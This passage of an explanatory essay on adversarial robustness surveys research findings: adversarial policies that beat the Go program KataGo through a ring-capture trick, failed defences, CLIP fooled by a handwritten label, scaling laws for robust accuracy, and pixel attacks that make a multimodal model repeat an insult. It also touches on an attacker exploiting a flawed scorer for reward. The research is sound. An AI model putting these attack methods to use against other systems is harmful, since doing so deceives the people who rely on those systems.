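*s* is the state of the game, *a*α is the attacker's action and *a*ν is the victim's, drawn from its fixed strategy πν. *T* gives the next state under the real rules, and *T*α gives it as the attacker experiences it. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and needs to observe only the victim's actions. The victim always acts on the true *s*, whereas in a pixel attack it would act on *s* + δ, an altered version of the state that the game might never produce.

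This removes some of the usual objections to adversarial examples. The input can't be dismissed as impossible, since legal play produced it. The attack needs no perturbation budget because the rules already limit what the attacker can do, and the final score replaces human labels as the test of an error. As Gleave and colleagues point out, other road users trying to fool a self-driving car face a similar limit.

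*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar restriction to models that predict the next move in a game. One of its attacks plays only legal moves, choosing whichever makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one.

Attackers in cooperative games need a further restriction, because one whose goal is to minimise the team's score can stop doing its own part, which reveals nothing about its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) searches for weaknesses in a way that rules out this self-sabotage. In the games that Gleave and colleagues used, one side's loss is the other's win, so an attacker gains nothing by sabotaging itself.

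Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut the blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against this blocker could no longer play well against normal ones. Training against both kinds mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. The retraining may therefore have fixed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

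### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots played their games worse than people would, so a lack of skill might explain their failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It plays better when it also searches, which means trying out sequences of moves and running the network on the resulting positions. Visits measure the amount of search and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

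The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the parameters or calculate gradients. It started with a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo, beginning with early ones and moving on to stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

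The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The flaw was fairly shallow, since the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games after Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change.

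They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It also beat the original program, without the passing trick:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search helped KataGo, but no practical amount would have made it safe from this opponent.

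### A ring of stones

The second attacker wins by drawing KataGo into building a ring:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed loop.
3. The attacker surrounds the loop from outside, gradually filling the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the attacker captures the whole loop.

A person could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the loop first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate drops too late, often one move before the capture.

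The attacker beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Some researchers had expected cycles like this, which resemble rock-paper-scissors, to become rare among very strong Go players. The attacker's losses to amateurs also show that Wang and colleagues had not simply found a way to train a strong program with less compute.

A Go expert on the team also learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. The same trick beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and other players have used it against several more programs. The automated attacker transferred less well,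 winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs, and it plays badly otherwise, so even these wins suggest a shared weakness.

People can describe KataGo's error in a sentence and exploit it by hand, whereas most adversarial perturbations of pictures look like noise, so the error is a clearer case of a shortcut. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), KataGo's creator explains that rules of thumb for judging whether a group will survive work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. Loops are rare in self-play, so training does little to teach the network the exception.

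### Three attempts to fix it

Go seems a good game for building a robust program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that programs already play far better than people, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and the known attack is simple enough to explain to a novice. They tested three defences, each against the original attacker and against newly trained ones.

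KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began to start some self-play games from positions with loops, 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

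| Defence | Wins by the original attacker | Wins by a new attacker at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions | None | 27% (December 2023 version), 56% (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent at most | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% |

All the new attackers in the table used loops, with only minor differences in size and shape to a human eye. Another attacker used a new tactic, leading the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

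The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that was trained separately against the agent produced by the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defended version was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attackers of the first two defences used between 5% and 26% of the computation that had gone into their targets. The transformer is a less convincing example of an attack that needs little computation, because its attacker used more than four times as much as the transformer, counting the original attacker's training. The transformer had also trained only briefly, and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players.

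Because Go has no perturbation budget, Tseng and colleagues needed another standard of robustness. Under one of their definitions, a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and reliably get a much better result. All three defended programs failed this test because an amateur could have escaped the attacks almost every time.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same gap between known and new attackers in settings with more than two parties. The protection that agents gained from retraining collapsed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

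### Whether the flaw is one missing concept

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, describes two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful possibility. Nearly all the reliable attacks involve loops, so a program that handled loops correctly would defeat most of them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers to process both local detail and the whole board. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a loop, the original attacker won 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Both networks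 were trained on the same human games, so the architecture probably caused the difference. But the networks were small, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker, which is the test that the other defences failed.

Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the concept is hard to learn even from many examples. Training on one kind of loop did not protect KataGo against slightly different ones. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that punishes their shared mistake. They propose training against a wider variety of opponents, but in their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. A faster search might help, such as MADRID (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025), which looks for situations that expose an agent's errors without training an attacker.

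According to Wu's 2026 account, added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but some failures remain because loops can combine with other features of the board in so many ways. He considers the underlying research problem unsolved, and says that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples. KataGo has since changed its architecture. Its training site announced the first official version to support transformers in July 2026, and self-play was using them by mid-September. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient but does not mention loops.

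### A superhuman player with a bad blind spot

KataGo's losses are strong evidence that a system does not become robust just by becoming good enough at its task. KataGo was far better than any person, had trained against an opponent in every game, and had no human labels to mislead it. The attack used legal moves, so meaningless inputs cannot explain the failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and results from Go alone cannot show how common such errors are elsewhere.

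KataGo's losses are much weaker evidence about systems with the wrong goals. KataGo was trained to win, and nothing in these games suggests that it was pursuing anything else. It lost because it misjudged which groups would survive, and it would win more games if it judged loops correctly. The CoinRun agent had the reverse problem, since it could still play skillfully but ran past the coin.

The attacker's behaviour may be more relevant to alignment than KataGo's. The attacker was rewarded only for winning, and it learned to exploit its opponent's mistakes instead of playing well, much as Goodfellow expected a reward maximiser to exploit a flawed scorer. But its designers helped by letting it consult KataGo's network and practise against a frozen copy of KataGo. A program that kept learning during the attack would be harder to beat, although Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical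 systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

It is less clear how much the flaw matters when nobody is deliberately searching for it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attack. That fits the narrow reading, on which ordinary use rarely reaches such errors. It also means years of use by expert players had not revealed a mistake that amateurs can avoid.

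## Whether more data, larger models or new architectures removed the problem

KataGo remained beatable after changes to its training data and architecture. Image classifiers are a closer test of such changes, because researchers have varied their design, data and size for more than a decade while attacking them in much the same way. On the narrow reading, at least one of these changes should have removed most adversarial examples as a side effect.

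### Capsule networks and vision transformers

Convolutional networks detect the parts of an object without keeping close track of how they fit together. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed capsule networks as an alternative. A capsule is a group of artificial neurons that records whether a part is present, along with its position and orientation. The network uses each part to predict where the whole object should be, and it recognises a face, for example, only if the predictions from the eyes, nose and mouth agree. Scattered noise would presumably have trouble producing predictions that agree.

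In 2018, Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst tested a capsule network on photographs of toys in five classes. A one-step attack pushed an ordinary network's accuracy well below the 20% expected from guessing, but the capsule network's accuracy never fell below that level. The capsule network also did better against a repeated version of the attack. However, it had no clear advantage on pictures made to fool a different network, which suggested that its gradient was harder for attackers to use but that its errors remained.

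Stronger attacks removed the advantage of capsule networks. Felix Michels and others reported in 2019 that they could fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. Two years later, Jindong Gu, Baoyuan Wu and Volker Tresp attacked the capsules' votes directly, which avoided the slow calculation that combines them. Their attack also got past a detector that checked whether the network could reconstruct the image from its own output. Capsule networks never became common, and the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* is a wide residual network, a convolutional design from 2016.

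Comparisons published in 2021 disagreed about whether vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Rulin Shao and others found them harder to attack. Kaleel Mahmood and others found no advantage against an attacker who knew the parameters, although adversarial examples transferred poorly between the two designs. Later that year, Yutong Bai and others argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair, because the transformers had often been larger or trained with more data and better methods. When they gave convolutional networks the transformers' training methods, the two resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, so the transformers' apparent advantage against attacks had come largely from their training. The transformers kept an advantage only on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

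### A handwritten label on an apple

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, differed from earlier classifiers in its data and training task as well as its size. It was trained on about 400 million captioned images, and it classified drawings and unusual photographs much more accurately than classifiers trained on ImageNet. If machine vision was fragile because its training data was too narrow, CLIP was a good candidate to fix the problem.

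In March 2021, Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP had given the correct variety, Granny Smith, a probability of 85.6%, but with the label on, it gave "iPod" 99.7%. The attack required no gradients, search or knowledge of the model's parameters. It worked because CLIP had learned to read, which helps in matching pictures with captions, but did not distinguish an object from a word written on it, as a person would. CLIP's ability to read made possible a kind of error that a classifier unable to read could not make.

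CLIP also still made the old kind of error. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched very strongly with a description such as "a photo of a bedroom". The samples looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, against about 20 for real photographs. Samples for a string of random letters varied in just as many directions, so by this measure "a photo of a bedroom" narrows down the images CLIP will match about as little as a meaningless string does.

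### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved their square-root rule for a simple kind of data. Each class follows a bell curve in *d* dimensions, and the noise is just low enough for a single example to teach an accurate classifier. If an attacker can change each input value by ε, the number of examples *n* that a robust classifier needs lies between two limits:

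$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here *c* and *c′* are constants. The lower limit holds for every possible learning algorithm, so no improvement in training could get round it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an input has 10,000 values, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can use one labelled example as its weights. It multiplies each value of a new input by the matching value of the example, adds up the products, and predicts the example's class if the total is positive. For a new input of the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

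But most of each weight is noise. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.25, a twentieth of its normal variation, can exploit the noise in all 10,000 weights at once. This lowers the total by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong slightly more than half the time. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights to a fifth. The same attack then lowers the total by about 2,900, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

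The noise has to grow with the fourth root of *d* for one example to remain just enough for ordinary accuracy as inputs get larger. The number of examples needed to average the noise away grows with the square of the noise, and so with the square root of *d*. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so on this model a classifier for such photographs would need about seven times as many examples for the same ε.

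Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real pictures, which do not follow bell curves. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. On handwritten digits, the two figures were close. They attribute the difference to the digits being almost purely black and white, which lets a network discard small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white. In a theoretical version of such data, rounding removed the need for extra examples.

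This result offers a plausible explanation for slow progress under the narrow reading, since a training set can be large enough for accuracy and still far too small for robustness. It also gives reason to expect adversarial examples even when the learning method has no bug.

### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested whether more data would help in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They took 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the large collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a new network adversarially on the old and new pictures together. The extra pictures improved robustness because a robust network mainly needs to give the same answer when a picture is changed slightly, and learning to do this depends more on pictures than on labels. On photographs of house numbers, using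 the true labels instead of the classifier's guesses added at most one percentage point to the gain in robustness.

The most useful comparison in the study is between networks that had the same pictures but different training.

| Training | Extra pictures | No attack | Under the best attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, by Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| A later form of adversarial training | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
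| Adversarial | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Training on eleven times as much data made the adversarially trained network more robust and more accurate, but the ordinarily trained network still had no robustness. RobustBench lists the best of these networks at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard test released later.

The next gains came without new photographs. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, stopped robust accuracy from declining late in training, while images from two other kinds of generator did not. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reported 66.10% robust accuracy using a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures. The best earlier results were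 57.14% with those pictures alone and 65.87% with extra real ones. Even very blurry images drawn from a bell curve fitted to each class added almost a percentage point.

The generator was trained only on pictures that were also available to the classifier, so the problem was not only a shortage of information. Adversarial training had been failing to use all the information in the original pictures.

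### The CIFAR-10 record

The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The first figure comes from testing against a weaker set of attacks than the rest.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46% | Multi-step adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Unlabelled photographs (Carmon and colleagues) |
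| 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.10% | Generated images in place of extra photographs (Gowal and colleagues) |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Better generated images and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | A better balance of network size and data, and more computation |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A change made after training |

The last gain, of 1.57 points, came from changing how the network handles its internal features, not from scale. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) left the parameters of the 73.71% network unchanged. They measured the average of each feature over the training pictures, then made the network replace any value close to that average with the average itself. They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but that an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also has a gradient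 of zero, the property that misled testers in 2018. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradient, but the gain still calls for more caution than the original 73.71%.

*VanillaBench* still listed 75.28% as the best result in July 2026. None of the 98 networks it compared dates from after 2024, so the lack of improvement may partly reflect a loss of interest in the benchmark. Amini and colleagues' best scores were lower on harder tests, at 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the budget was half the usual size.

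Making a network robust also still lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record network classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Averaged over the whole leaderboard, robust networks score 12 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

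Adversarial training has moved networks' categories somewhat closer to human ones. Salvatore and colleagues found that, for the most robust networks they tested, the images a network confidently assigns to a class varied in about 250 directions. That is less than a tenth of the number for an ordinary network, but still far more than for real photographs. For a few classes, such as horse and deer, an image picked at random from those a robust network confidently assigns to the class looked like the animal, but most still looked like noise.

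### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether the remaining gap was just a matter of scale. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, the formula they fitted reduces to

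$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *L* is the loss on attacked pictures, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the loss that would remain however large they became.

The formula indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about a percentage point higher. A larger training run, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, produced the network that scored 73.71%.

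Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is nearly a billion times the computation they used to set their own record, so the forecast extends the curve far beyond any measurement. It also assumes a generator that makes perfect CIFAR-10 pictures. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, and the researchers concluded that progress would have to come from these rather than from scale alone.

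To find out why accuracy would level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each one. If people got all the other pictures right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had made a horse, say, look like another animal.

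As with Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, the new answer is arguably correct, so the usual score understates how robust the best networks are. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%. A gap of about 17 points remains, though here too nobody designed the pictures to fool people. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team, and the close match between people and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

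### What ordinary scaling achieves

Developers usually make classifiers larger for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reported that widening a small network gave no real robustness, because a stronger attack defeated the wider versions too. That agrees with Carmon and colleagues' 0% result, but both findings concern tiny changes that an attacker calculates for a specific network.

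In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed pictures in ways that people can see but easily ignore, such as colour shifts, patterned masks, blur, noise and artistic renditions. Attack success is the share of pictures that a model got right before the change and wrong after it. On average, it was 3.2% lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times as large.

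Those figures are percentage points, as the fitted lines show:

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) \qquad\quad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

For a model trained on 1.2 million images, the first line gives an attack success rate of about 36%. Halving that means removing 18 points, which would take 5.7 tenfold increases in data. The training set would have to be over 500,000 times as large, with more than 600 billion images. (If the 3.2% had been a proportional cut for each tenfold increase, halving would have taken about 21 of them.) Increasing model size looks far more effective. The second line gives 42% for a model with 25.6 million parameters, and halving that would take about 37 times as many, or roughly 950 million, which several of the tested models already have. This line can't continue for long, because it would reach zero at about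 35 billion parameters.

Larger models usually train on more data, so a trend line fitted to either one alone includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop in attack success of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 for a tenfold increase in size. On those figures, extra data alone could never halve attack success in practice. But the models also differed in design and in the quality of their data. The best model, with an average attack success of 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better.

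People still did better than the models. Six participants stayed above 93% accuracy under the most disruptive masks, while the best models were about 87% accurate at the heaviest setting. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks or choose their changes by searching for one model's mistakes, so the study measures something closer to distribution shift than to an attack.

### More computation at the time of use

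A newer proposal is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, without changing its training. In early 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning drove the success rate of many text attacks on their models towards zero. According to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), it helped less against images. Images made to fool a different company's chatbot succeeded 46% of the time against a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts images, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown.

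McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model perceives the picture well enough to reason about it. They compared versions with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They gave each version a photograph of baseball players with an insult written across it, and the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

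The written insult resembles the label on the apple, and four years later an explicit warning still protected only a model that was already robust. For that model, which had extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1 after 300 steps. It made almost no difference to the model with moderate adversarial training (7.0 against 7.2), and it made the ordinary model easier to attack.

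Longer reasoning did not remove the problem either. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from it until researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly. At least for pictures, extra computation when a model is used therefore adds to adversarial training but has not replaced it.

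### How the predictions did

The proposed cures look better or worse depending on how the model was trained and on which changes it has to resist.

| | Tiny changes within a fixed budget | Visible changes that a person would ignore |
|---|---|---|
| More scale, ordinary training | 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with 500,000 extra pictures | Gradual improvement, mostly with model size |
| More scale, adversarial training | From 46% to about 74% on CIFAR-10 in seven years | Protection mainly against changes like those in training |

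Capsule networks, transformers, CLIP and larger datasets all failed to make models robust (top left cell). This is the table's strongest evidence against the narrow reading, on which robustness should have come as a by-product of ordinary progress. The top right cell fits that reading better, since ordinary progress has made classifiers less easily confused by fog, masks and drawings. The general reading, on which the weakness shrinks slowly unless training targets it, fits the left-hand column well. It is harder to square with the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, where the largest models improved quite quickly with size although nobody had trained them to resist the changes it tested.

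Schmidt and colleagues' prediction that robustness would need more data held up well for networks trained adversarially. Mądry and colleagues were too optimistic in claiming that secure networks were within reach. Seven years later, the best network still misclassified a quarter of small images from ten classes when attackers could alter each image only within a limit that researchers had chosen for convenience.

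The bottom right cell has the least evidence. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a standard network on pictures covered with patterned masks. Its resistance to those masks carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours. Nobody has written down the full set of changes that a person would ignore, and no scaling law exists for that set, so the computation needed to cover it is unknown.

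Results on CIFAR-10 bear out Christiano's prediction that getting every slightly altered picture right would take a larger network and more data. Nobody has yet used enough of both to test whether adversarial training would then work. If Bartoldson and colleagues' curve holds, success would take about 10³⁰ operations for ten classes of tiny picture, which is far more computing than anyone would devote to the problem. That amount is still finite, and better methods may reduce it, so on small perturbations the evidence leans towards Christiano and against Yudkowsky's view that no bounded amount of computing power would help. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with any input a powerful search might reach, a range that includes the right-hand column but goes well beyond it.
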